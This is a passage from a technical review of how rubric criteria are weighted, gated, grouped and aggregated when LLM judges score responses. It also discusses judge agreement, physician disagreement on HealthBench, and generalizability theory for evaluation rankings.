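Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method. Their method identified the preferred response more often than equal weighting did on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once was less reliable, changing the result by −0.9 to +0.8 points relative to equal weighting. They chose two of their method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have helped it somewhat. The method also requires 56 questions for a rubric with eight criteria and 240 for one with sixteen, before any reconsideration.

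Criteria with equal weights can also have unequal influence on the total when a judge gives continuous scores instead of verdicts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, scored each criterion by how much more probable the judge found "yes" than "no". They then measured the gap in average score between responses that met a criterion and responses that didn't. At equal weights, a criterion with a gap of 30 has three times as much influence on the total as one with a gap of 10.

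Surprisingly, the rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues removed these differences by using the correct labels to give every criterion the same gap. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. If a judge's scores have smaller gaps on vague general criteria than on concrete instance-level ones, the general level will count for less than its official weight, which may not be a bad thing.

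### Double counting

The warfarin rubric covers the danger of bleeding at two levels. An answer whose only fault is omitting that danger therefore fails both a dimension-specific and an instance-level criterion, whereas one whose only fault is offering no alternative painkiller fails a single instance-level criterion.

| | Missing danger | Missing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in flat score | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
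| Loss in level-balanced score | 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.25 | 1/12 = 0.083 |

Omitting the danger lowers the score by twice as much as omitting the alternative under flat scoring, and by three times as much under level-balanced scoring. Balancing the levels therefore doesn't remove double counting, and in this case it makes the imbalance larger.

Overlapping criteria can also reward a response too much. In another example by Yang and colleagues, one response explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours, while the other gives less information but makes a recommendation. Three overlapping criteria all reward the recommendation, so the less informative response wins.

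Unlike *GIM*, which bans overlap, *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues for removing only exact duplicates. In that paper, models in different roles write criteria for the same prompt. If models in several roles independently write similar criteria, the agreement may be a sign that what they cover matters, and a model that merges those criteria may introduce its own biases. This argument is weaker for layered rubrics, because the criteria may not be independent. For example, the author of an instance-level criterion on bleeding may have been following the shared criterion on danger, in which case the overlap isn't further evidence that bleeding matters.

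Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tackle overlap with both filters and weights. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, works as follows:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
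3. One filter discards any criterion that favours a response by a weak model, Llama3-8B, over a response by a stronger one, GPT-4o.
4. Another filter removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
5. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
6. A program gives smaller weights to criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together.

On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The rule in the second step works against general criteria because most competent responses meet them.

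For the last step, Shen and colleagues use what they call whitened uniform weights:

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly the verdicts on each pair of criteria vary together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose a rubric has three criteria whose verdicts have equal variance. Two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with them. The two correlated criteria each get a weight of $1/\sqrt{1.9}$, or about 0.73, and the third gets 1. The pair then has 59% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weights. Replacing the pair with one criterion would reduce that share to 50%, so the weights remove only about half of the excess.

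The method sets the weights without human labels. Shen and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of responses by GPT-4o, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the better response.

| Criteria and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
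|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Criteria from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive method, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Recursive method, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Recursive method, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

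Whitened weights beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points and model-chosen weights by about one point. Which models wrote the sample responses mattered more. Even with whitened weights, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote all eight responses, instead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each writing some.

The filter in the third step treats the stronger model's response as better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong in areas where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend turning off or replacing the filter there. In the warfarin case, the filter could discard a criterion that rewards a short, cautious answer just because GPT-4o wrote a longer one.

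### Mandatory criteria as a gate

In an ordinary weighted score, enough minor successes can make up for any failure. Aich and colleagues calculated how much of its score a response keeps when it meets every criterion except one that most of their simulated specialists called essential. In the worst case for each rubric, it kept an average of 95%.

A gate prevents this by making some criteria mandatory. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses one to score 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the request is often wrong. In one task, a manager asks for an improvement plan for a senior engineer who has driven colleagues away. The files show that the engineer once sued an employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who understands three critical systems. A conventional plan with goals such as joining code reviews could help the engineer in court, because the company couldn't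 prove that colleagues had cooperated.

Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. The score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the response fails any mandatory criterion} \\ 0.40 + 0.35\,g + 0.25\,i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ and $i$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the response meets. A response that meets all the mandatory criteria, four good-to-have ones and two ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10, or 0.78. If it fails one mandatory criterion, it scores zero, whereas its flat score would fall only from 11/15 to 10/15. The three groups in *KWBench* are priorities, not levels of scope, because all 15 criteria belong to one task.

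Maloo argues that strengths elsewhere in a response can't make up for some professional errors. In one task, the model writes an improvement plan for an engineer. A single legally dangerous goal compromises the whole plan, because the engineer's lawyer needs only one flaw to challenge it. Every leading model in the study wrote a conventional plan and scored zero on this task.

The best model on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. Without a gate, these answers would have earned substantial credit for careful work on the wrong problem. Much stronger models have come out since, so the pass rate is dated, but the difference between gated and ungated scoring doesn't depend on it.

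A gate also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect response has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of five mandatory criteria. At an error rate of 5%, the chance rises to 23%. Maloo used a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and did not measure its agreement with other judges or collect scores from human professionals.

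Maloo's main reply to the worry about noise is that models scored about equally well on the tasks they passed, with the top eight averaging between 76.6% and 84.1%. This is weak evidence, because every passing response automatically gets at least 40%, and averages over dozens of tasks tend to be close together anyway.

Poeltl and colleagues designed their pass rule to allow for the judge's errors. Every final figure in a spreadsheet must be correct, which a program checks. The other criteria fall into four groups, and a spreadsheet may fail one to three criteria in each, depending on the group's importance. Their judge wrongly failed 1.82% of satisfied criteria. If no failures were allowed across 109 such criteria, a perfect spreadsheet would pass only about 14% of the time. Under their rule it passes 94.6% of the time, but some spreadsheets with real faults also pass.

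Other developers vary the strictness of the gate:

- *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a manufacturing task in which the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If a simulation shows a collision or a gouge in the material, the agent scores zero, however close the finished shape is to the target.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) grades essential criteria on a scale from 0 to 1. A response scores zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. A single partial success is allowed.

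The softer rule makes sense for training. If all of a model's attempts at a prompt fail a strict gate, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which attempt came closest to passing.

In a layered rubric, a gate can use criteria from any level. If the advice against ibuprofen is mandatory in the warfarin rubric, the answer that approved ibuprofen with food scores zero instead of 0.25. A shared mandatory criterion, such as a warning about any serious danger, would apply the same gate to every health question, but a weak judge could pass the dangerous answer. With instance-level gates, the pass rate also depends on how strict each rubric's author was.

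### Grouping criteria into a tree

A rubric for a single prompt can also have layers. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such layers help a model write criteria, help a judge apply them, or improve the final score. They used 1,500 prompts with expert criteria, half from HealthBench and half from *RubricBench*. They grouped each prompt's criteria into a tree, with related criteria under a common heading.

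In the writing test, a model produced either a plain list of criteria or a tree that it built by splitting broad headings. Because a tree takes several calls to the model, the researchers also ran the list method the same number of times. Two judge models then checked how many of the expert criteria each rubric covered.

| Method | Coverage, DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Coverage, Llama-3.1-405B as judge |
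|---|---|---|
| One list | 52.17% | 42.11% |
| Lists with matched calls | 56.78% | 41.13% |
| Tree | 57.39% | 43.90% |

With the same number of calls, the tree's advantage was only 0.6 points under one judge and 2.8 under the other. Trees also produced about 2.3 points more criteria that were valid but missing from the expert rubrics, under either judge. However, Qian and colleagues averaged the results of the repeated lists. Combining the lists and removing duplicates would have been a tougher test, because each new list can add criteria the others missed.

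In the judging test, the researchers edited good responses to break chosen expert criteria and no others. The judge succeeded only if it identified exactly the broken criteria. It checked the criteria in one of three ways: seeing each one alone, seeing each one with the full path of headings above it, or routing from the top down. In routing, the judge first picks the headings where it suspects a fault, then examines only the criteria below them.

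| Judge and broken criteria | Alone | With full path | Top-down routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one criterion | 26.84% | 30.77% | 26.78% |
| DeepSeek, several under one heading | 11.67% | 12.21% | 10.73% |
| DeepSeek, several under different headings | 23.92% | 28.18% | 16.44% |
| Llama, one criterion | 33.91% | 37.25% | 32.35% |
| Llama, several under one heading | 14.17% | 16.46% | 13.73% |
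| Llama, several under different headings | 40.60% | 41.94% | 38.45% |

Using the full path helped in all six settings, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Routing did worse than judging each criterion alone, slightly in some cases and much worse in others, because a judge that wrongly passes a heading skips all the criteria under it.

To test whether the headings' meaning mattered or only the longer prompt, the researchers replaced the headings with unrelated ones. The correct headings did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than two points. For DeepSeek and a single broken criterion, the wrong headings worked about as well as the right ones, although the path had improved accuracy by almost four points in the main test. Some of the benefit may therefore not come from the headings' meaning.

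Qian and colleagues also studied what makes a single criterion useful in a calibration experiment on 750 *RubricBench* prompts. They wanted criteria that separate good responses from bad ones and on which different judges agree. They tried asking for these qualities in the instructions to the model that writes the criteria. They also tried calibration, testing revised criteria on six responses of varying quality with two judges and keeping the revisions that worked best.

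| Method | Spread between responses | Variance between judges | Invalid choices | Accuracy on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.511 | 0.275 | not applicable | 48.07% |
| Instructions that ask for good criteria | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 48.44% |
| Calibration | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.84% | 49.00% |
| Calibration after a validity check | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.93% |

Asking for better criteria barely changed their performance. Calibration had a larger effect, but nearly 18% of the revisions it selected failed a validity check. A criterion can separate responses consistently and still have little to do with the task. Checking validity first removed those revisions and gave the best accuracy. The gain over plain instructions was still under two percentage points, or about 14 of the 750 pairs. Accuracy was near 50%, which is no better than chance unless ties counted as errors.

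The ARTS-Hybrid method combines tree building, validity checks and calibration. It was the most accurate of five methods on five of six benchmark sets. On one of these sets, its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 50.4% without the validity checks and to 58.1% without calibration.

The last test kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the scoring rule. A flat weighted average picked the preferred response in 73.2% of cases with DeepSeek as the judge and 73.0% with Llama. Combining scores within each branch of the tree before combining the branches gave 72.6% and 71.3%. Adding whitened weights to the flat average gave 72.2% and 73.3%.

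Shen and colleagues found gains from whitened weights, and Yang and colleagues found that they beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points on fixed verdicts. Both used equal weights as the baseline, whereas the flat score here already weighted each criterion by its importance, from 1 to 5. Any sensible set of weights may provide much of the available improvement, which could explain why the result for whitened weights here seems to conflict with theirs.

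The trees group criteria by meaning within one prompt, so all their branches have the same scope. Combining branches resembles level-balanced scoring, but the results are only indirect evidence about general, dimension-specific and instance-level criteria. The experiment also compares two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't test the main argument for level-balanced scores, which concerns prompts with different numbers of criteria, such as A and B.

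## Does layering give both consistency and adaptability?

The usual argument for combining levels in a rubric is that no single level makes scores both consistent and specific to the prompt. Shared criteria make scores consistent because they hold every response to the same standard. Instance-level criteria make scores specific to the prompt because they describe what a good answer to it contains. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that each level keeps its advantage when the levels' scores are combined into one total.

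"Consistent" can mean at least four things, and a rubric level that improves one kind of consistency may do nothing for another or make it worse.

### Four kinds of consistency

| Kind | What it means for the warfarin question | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | One judge gives the same answer the same verdict tomorrow | Concrete wording, at any level |
| Agreement | Two judges give the same answer the same verdict | Shared definitions for judges who would otherwise have no guidance; instance-level criteria for judges who lack knowledge |
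| Comparability | A score of 0.7 here means the same as 0.7 on a question about tax | Shared criteria |
| Stability | Models keep their scores and ranking when the evaluator replaces the prompts | Many prompts, and shared criteria that carry over to new ones |

Repeatability is probably the smallest worry, at least for averages. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges that grade how AI agents use software tools. The judge Qwen3-32B graded 3,771 records at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Its alignment, the benchmark's measure for judges, changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Minor changes to the judge's instructions changed it by 1 to 5 points.

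An average score can stay steady while individual verdicts flip in both directions and cancel out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this on a safety benchmark, where noise between repeated runs was large for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. Stored replies can also make judges look more consistent than they are. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent each judging request three times, 99.8% of the repeats initially came back identical to the last character because the service was returning copies of its first reply.

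None of these tests compares rubric levels. How much interpretation a criterion requires probably matters more than its level, and an evaluator can write vague or concrete criteria at any level.

### ReportLogic: shared dimensions and specific checks

For agreement there is a direct comparison. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, study research reports written by AI systems. They leave factual accuracy and style aside and ask only whether a reader can follow and verify the argument. Eight dimensions, in three groups, apply to every report:

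- *Organisation:* the report takes a clear position on the question, its sections build towards that position, and it doesn't contradict itself.
- *Flow:* it introduces concepts before relying on them, and each passage leads to the next.
- *Argument:* it gives relevant evidence, explains how the evidence supports the conclusion, and deals with exceptions and counterarguments.

The benchmark compares two reports on the same question, and a model turns the dimensions into checks for each pair:

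1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet receives the research question, both reports and the eight definitions.
2. For each dimension, it writes a question that compares the two reports on a named claim. It adds an example of good work, an example of bad work and a hint about what to look for in the text.
3. A human annotator confirms that the question fits its dimension and that the examples match it. Faulty checks go back to the model.
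4. The annotator decides which report is better on each dimension and then overall, with ties allowed.

The general definition of the evidence dimension, for example, is whether key claims have enough relevant support. For two reports on carbon taxes, the check is which one gives more specific evidence that such a tax reduces emissions, such as emissions data or the experience of particular countries, and explains why that evidence justifies the claim. The bad example only asserts that the tax works.

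Zhao and colleagues tested what the checks add by having three trained annotators compare 200 randomly chosen pairs of reports under three conditions. The table shows agreement on the overall verdict, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| What the annotators received | Kappa | Raw agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.37 | 70.1% |
| General definitions of the eight dimensions | 0.67 | 78.7% |
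| Checks written for the two reports | 0.71 | 81.7% |

Specific checks gave the highest agreement, but 0.30 of the total gain of 0.34 had already come from the shared definitions.

Part of that first jump in kappa comes from a drop in the agreement expected by chance, which can be calculated from the two columns as about 0.53 without a rubric and 0.36 with the definitions. Annotators without a rubric must have chosen one of the three verdicts around 60% of the time or more, while the definitions led them to spread their verdicts more evenly. If chance agreement had stayed at 0.53, kappa would still have improved clearly, but only to about 0.55.

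Agreement rose by three percentage points from definitions to checks, or about 18 of the 600 comparisons between two annotators, which is small enough to be luck. It rose on seven of the eight dimensions and held steady on the other, which makes a modest real gain more likely, although the same people judged the same reports each time. Contradictions were the hardest fault to agree on, with a kappa of 0.35 under the definitions and 0.42 under the checks. They can be hard to spot because the conflicting statements in a long report may be pages apart. One report divided Chinese households into nine classes whose shares added up to more than 100%.

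LLM judges showed the same order, matching the human verdicts most often with the specific checks and least often with no rubric. This evidence is weaker because the people who gave those verdicts had used the specific checks themselves. BiGGen Bench's comparison has the same bias.

One could also object that the checks steer annotators towards the same answer without improving it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads both reports before it writes the checks, so its example of good work may resemble one of them. Three annotators who follow the same check will agree even if the check is misguided. The best reply is that annotators could reject a faulty check, and that the dimensions limit what a check can be about. But without an independent standard for which report was better, the study can't rule out the objection.

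The layers seem to help LLM judges differently from human raters. On DEER, the shared dimensions made the LLM judges agree less, and only adding expert notes on the task to the shared items made them agree more. People with no rubric may each start from their own idea of good logic, so a common definition helps them a great deal. Language models may already judge overall quality in roughly similar ways and need facts about the topic instead. In medical education, where examiners knew the subject well, the two direct comparisons slightly favoured generic rubrics.

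Instance-level criteria do not guarantee that judges will agree, either. In the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, where every question had its own criteria, two LLM judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for enumeration and depth.

### Physicians with the same criterion

If shared criteria make scores consistent, two physicians who apply the same criterion to the same response should usually agree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that each apply to many conversations. Usually two physicians judged each combination of conversation, response and criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

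A statistical model divided the variance in the verdicts by source:

- The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.
- The physician accounted for 2.4%, because some physicians are stricter than others.
- The remaining 81.8% had neither explanation.

The remainder includes real differences between responses as well as noise in how physicians judge particular cases, since a good answer and a bad one should get different verdicts on the same criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas go too far in treating all of it as noise. Physicians passed 77% of cases, and two people who each passed 77% at random would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, which corresponds to agreement beyond chance of about 0.36. By this rough calculation, around 60% of all the variation in verdicts arises between physicians judging the same response.

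The physicians disagree over what the criterion requires in a particular case, and very little of the disagreement comes from some being stricter than others. Two physicians can both accept that an answer should refer the user to a professional "if the decision needs one" and still disagree about whether a mild headache needs one. Giving judges the same wording therefore doesn't settle whether each response meets the criterion.

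Rewriting the worst criteria wouldn't help much either, since the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement itself.

Defenders of shared criteria can fairly reply that the data contain no instance-level criteria, so they can't show whether such criteria would increase agreement among physicians. Some of the disagreement also comes from the prompts. Physicians had separately labelled many of HealthBench's conversations by kind of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where medical knowledge was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. If a user asks about ibuprofen and warfarin without saying whether the father has already taken a dose, one physician may grade the answer as routine advice and another as a response to an emergency. The evaluator can add the missing fact to the prompt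 or state what to assume in an instance-level criterion.

These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain after such repairs. Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis in 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding.

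### Generalizability theory

Disagreement over single verdicts matters less if it averages out. An evaluator who publishes a ranking needs to know whether it would hold with different prompts and judges. Educational researchers built generalizability theory to answer this kind of question, originally about students, tasks and examiners. The theory treats a score as one sample from all the scores that other acceptable tasks and examiners could have produced. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), uses the example of 100 students who each answer four writing prompts, with two raters marking every answer.

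For AI systems, with every judge grading every system on every prompt, the variance of a single score splits into seven parts:

$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_{sp} + \sigma^2_{sj} + \sigma^2_{pj} + \sigma^2_{spj,e}$$

- $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between systems, which the evaluator wants to measure.
- $\sigma^2_p$ and $\sigma^2_j$ arise because some prompts are harder than others and some judges are stricter.
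- $\sigma^2_{sp}$ arises because each system does unusually well on some prompts and badly on others.
- $\sigma^2_{sj}$ arises because some judges favour particular systems.
- $\sigma^2_{pj}$ arises because a judge may be strict on one prompt and lenient on another.
- $\sigma^2_{spj,e}$ is whatever remains, including random error.

Only some of these can change a ranking. A hard prompt or a strict judge lowers every system's score equally. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, explains, relative error contains the parts that reorder the things being rated, while absolute error adds the parts that move all scores up or down. For a ranking based on $n_p$ prompts and $n_j$ judges, the relative error and the generalizability coefficient are

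$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{sp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{spj,e}}{n_p n_j} \qquad\qquad E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often want at least 0.8.

Here is an invented example. Let the variance between systems be 10, the system-by-prompt variance 60, the system-by-judge variance 1 and the remainder 40.

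| Design | Scores per system | Relative error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 1 judge | 20 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 10/16 = 0.63 |
| 20 prompts, 4 judges | 80 | 3 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3.75 | 10/13.75 = 0.73 |
| 80 prompts, 1 judge | 80 | 0.75 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.25 | 10/12.25 = 0.82 |

The last two designs need the same number of scores, but extra prompts help more than extra judges. Four judges who grade the same 20 answers can't correct for a set of prompts that happens to suit one system.

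Studies of people have often found this pattern. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared data on school science, school mathematics and military jobs. Differences in how individual people did on individual tasks accounted for 48% to 82% of the variance in scores, while the choice of rater hardly mattered. Reaching a coefficient of 0.8 would take 8 to 23 tasks in the school studies and 35 for Marine Corps riflemen. Differences of this kind were large even across six versions of one task, in which pupils wired up a circuit to work out what was inside a sealed box.

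Shared criteria have an advantage in layered rubrics because they cost nothing extra when the evaluator adds prompts. On a fixed budget, an evaluator might learn more about a model from 80 prompts with shared criteria than from 20 prompts that each have their own expert-written criteria.

### When judges matter more

The advice to add prompts fails if judges favour particular systems. If the system-by-judge variance in the invented example rises from 1 to 5, one judge with 80 prompts gives a coefficient of 0.62, while four judges with 20 prompts give 0.68. With a single judge, the coefficient can't exceed 10/15, or 0.67, however many prompts are added, because the term $\sigma^2_{sj}/n_j$ doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

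Anand measured this ceiling by having nine judges score 42 systems from 0 to 5 on four sets of prompts. A single judge could reach at most 0.60 on MT-Bench, but the pool included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. When the pool was limited to six current judges, the ceiling for a single judge was just under 0.80 on MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other sets. Better judges therefore reduce the problem considerably, though a single judge still falls slightly short of the usual standard on MT-Bench.

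The ceiling also depended on the judging procedure. Replacing Anand's generic standard rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, a ten-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Each reference answer guides judging on a single prompt, so instance-level criteria might likewise stop judges from relying on their style preferences. But the experiment introduced the instructions, scale and reference answers together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reference answers.

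The main source of error also depends on the benchmark and on how the score will be used. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%. The safety figure includes differences in how lenient judges are overall, which matter for a claim that a model gives safe answers 94% of the time but would cancel out in a ranking. Messing recommends running a small pilot with several judges and prompts before spending the rest of the budget.

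### Rubrics nested in prompts

The formula assumes that the rubric stays the same. When each prompt has its own criteria, the rubric changes whenever the prompt does, and two kinds of variance merge:

$$\sigma^2_{p}\ \text{becomes}\ \sigma^2_{p} + \sigma^2_{r:p} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2_{sp}\ \text{becomes}\ \sigma^2_{sp} + \sigma^2_{s(r:p)}$$

The notation $r{:}p$ means that rubrics are nested in prompts, so each rubric belongs to only one prompt. In the first sum, $\sigma^2_{r:p}$ is the variance due to some rubrics being stricter than others. In the second, $\sigma^2_{s(r:p)}$ is the variance due to rubrics favoring different systems. For example, one expert might require the warfarin answer to include advice on cold remedies, while another might not. The first expert's rubric would favor a system that habitually mentions related products.

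With only one rubric per prompt, an evaluator can't separate how hard a question is from how demanding its rubric's author was. A low average on the warfarin question could reflect either. NCME calls this kind of confounding "the problem of one". The obvious remedy is to have two experts independently write rubrics for a sample of the prompts, then grade the same answers with both.

Differences in strictness between rubrics have little effect on how systems rank. Every system is scored with the same rubrics, so the first sum drops out of the relative error, and the second shrinks as prompts are added. But scores on different prompts aren't comparable, because each score depends directly on how strict that prompt's rubric is. Instance-level criteria are therefore compatible with a fair ranking of models, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a model is better at health questions than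 at tax questions.

Rao and Callison-Burch's results fit this pattern. Their two judges agreed more consistently on which questions were hard than on which research system was best. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with one judge (p = 0.003) but not with the other (p = 0.219). A question in that experiment may have been "hard" only because its rubric was demanding.

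Rankings are more likely to be distorted when the criteria for judging a system change with its opponent, as in OpenRS and ReportLogic. The strictness of the criteria then no longer affects every system equally, so it adds error to comparisons between systems.

Replacing a benchmark's prompts also makes scores hard to compare between editions, because the shared criteria carry over but the new prompts need new instance-level criteria. If every model's average then falls by five points, the new prompts may be harder or their criteria stricter. Keeping some old prompts and their rubrics in the new edition would show whether the models themselves had changed.

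### Predicting verdicts without the response

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that criteria differ in strictness. They had Qwen2.5-7B grade four models' answers to HealthBench's prompts on the conversation-specific criteria. They then trained a small language model to predict those verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the response. The predictor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "unmet" verdicts, was 0.80 to 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5. Predictions also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, which is not about medicine.

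Bagaria and colleagues see this as a warning, because a verdict should depend on the response. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail", so the wording of the criteria may be influencing its verdicts.

But much of the result may only reflect that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which is normal in a benchmark. A sensible person could guess many of the verdicts too. For example, few answers to the woman in labour will recommend rotating the baby's shoulders, so "unmet" is a good prediction for that criterion before anyone has read a response.

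To separate bad judging from difficulty, the researchers ran two further tests. In one, a model wrote pairs of responses, one satisfying a criterion and the other violating it. The judge's verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and changed the wrong way in 17.8%. In the other test, they kept the response but reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's.

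The failures on reversed criteria are less serious than these figures suggest. In most of them, the judge marked both versions of the criterion as unmet, which can be correct. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the user to see a doctor" and "advises the user not to see a doctor". The failures on reversed responses are harder to excuse. But the judge and the model that wrote the responses each had only 7 billion parameters. Judges of that size are far weaker than the ones evaluators can use today, so the flip rates are weak evidence about current practice. The predictability of verdicts doesn't depend on a bad judge, so it is likely to persist with better ones.

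The cause hardly matters when comparing scores between prompts. If the criteria for the tax question are easy to meet, a score of 0.7 on it is mediocre, while 0.7 on a demanding warfarin rubric may be excellent.

An evaluator can partly correct for this by subtracting the average score of a fixed panel of reference models on each question. Suppose the panel averages 0.5 on the warfarin question and 0.9 on the tax question. A model that scores 0.7 on both is 0.2 above the panel on the first and 0.2 below it on the second. These adjusted scores are comparable only as measures of how a model performs relative to the panel, and they don't show whether its advice is safe.

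Even a shared criterion can be harder to meet for some prompts than for others. "The response includes a warning about any serious danger" is easy to meet when a user wants to mix bleach and ammonia, and harder when the danger is an interaction between two common medicines. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a reader of the scores can easily overlook the difference. Shared criteria still have the advantage that equal scores at least concern the same quality.

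### Putting the levels together

Instance-level criteria are most likely to suit the prompt when an expert writes them. In the interventional transfer experiment, editing an answer to satisfy a model's rubric improved its score on the expert's criteria little or not at all. A badly chosen criterion can be specific to a prompt and still be a poor way to judge answers to it.

The claim that no single level gives both consistency and adaptability also needs qualifying. ReportLogic's annotators answer only the specific checks, but each check belongs to one of eight dimensions, so Zhao and colleagues can report how often each model wins on evidence or coherence across all the questions. VisualArtifactSpec does something similar with anchors. Both designs use shared and specific material without needing a separate set of scored criteria for each level. So someone could accept the whole argument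 for layering and still reject MTalk-Bench's side-by-side format.

DEER provides most of the evidence that the two kinds of material complement each other. Scoring with both the fixed items and the expert notes matched experts' scores better than scoring with either alone, which supports combining them for accuracy, though the test was small. ReportLogic can't confirm this because none of its annotators received specific checks written without the shared dimensions.

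The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that each level keeps its advantage in a combined total. Suppose a model meets all the shared criteria and half of the instance-level ones on both the warfarin question and the tax question. Its totals are equal if the rubrics have the same number of criteria at each level. But if one instance-level list is stricter, meeting half of it is harder, so the totals aren't comparable even though the scores on the shared criteria are. Changing the weights of the levels only changes how much this affects the total.

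Reporting the levels separately avoids the loss. An evaluator can use the shared criteria to compare subjects, and the full rubric to rank models on the same prompts. This works less well when strong models meet nearly all the shared criteria, or when the judge lacks the knowledge to apply them. The specific checks can then inform the shared verdict. For example, a judge that has just marked the warning about bleeding as missing has good reason to fail the answer on "any serious danger" too. The shared score then measures the same quality on every prompt, but its accuracy depends on whether someone wrote the right check.
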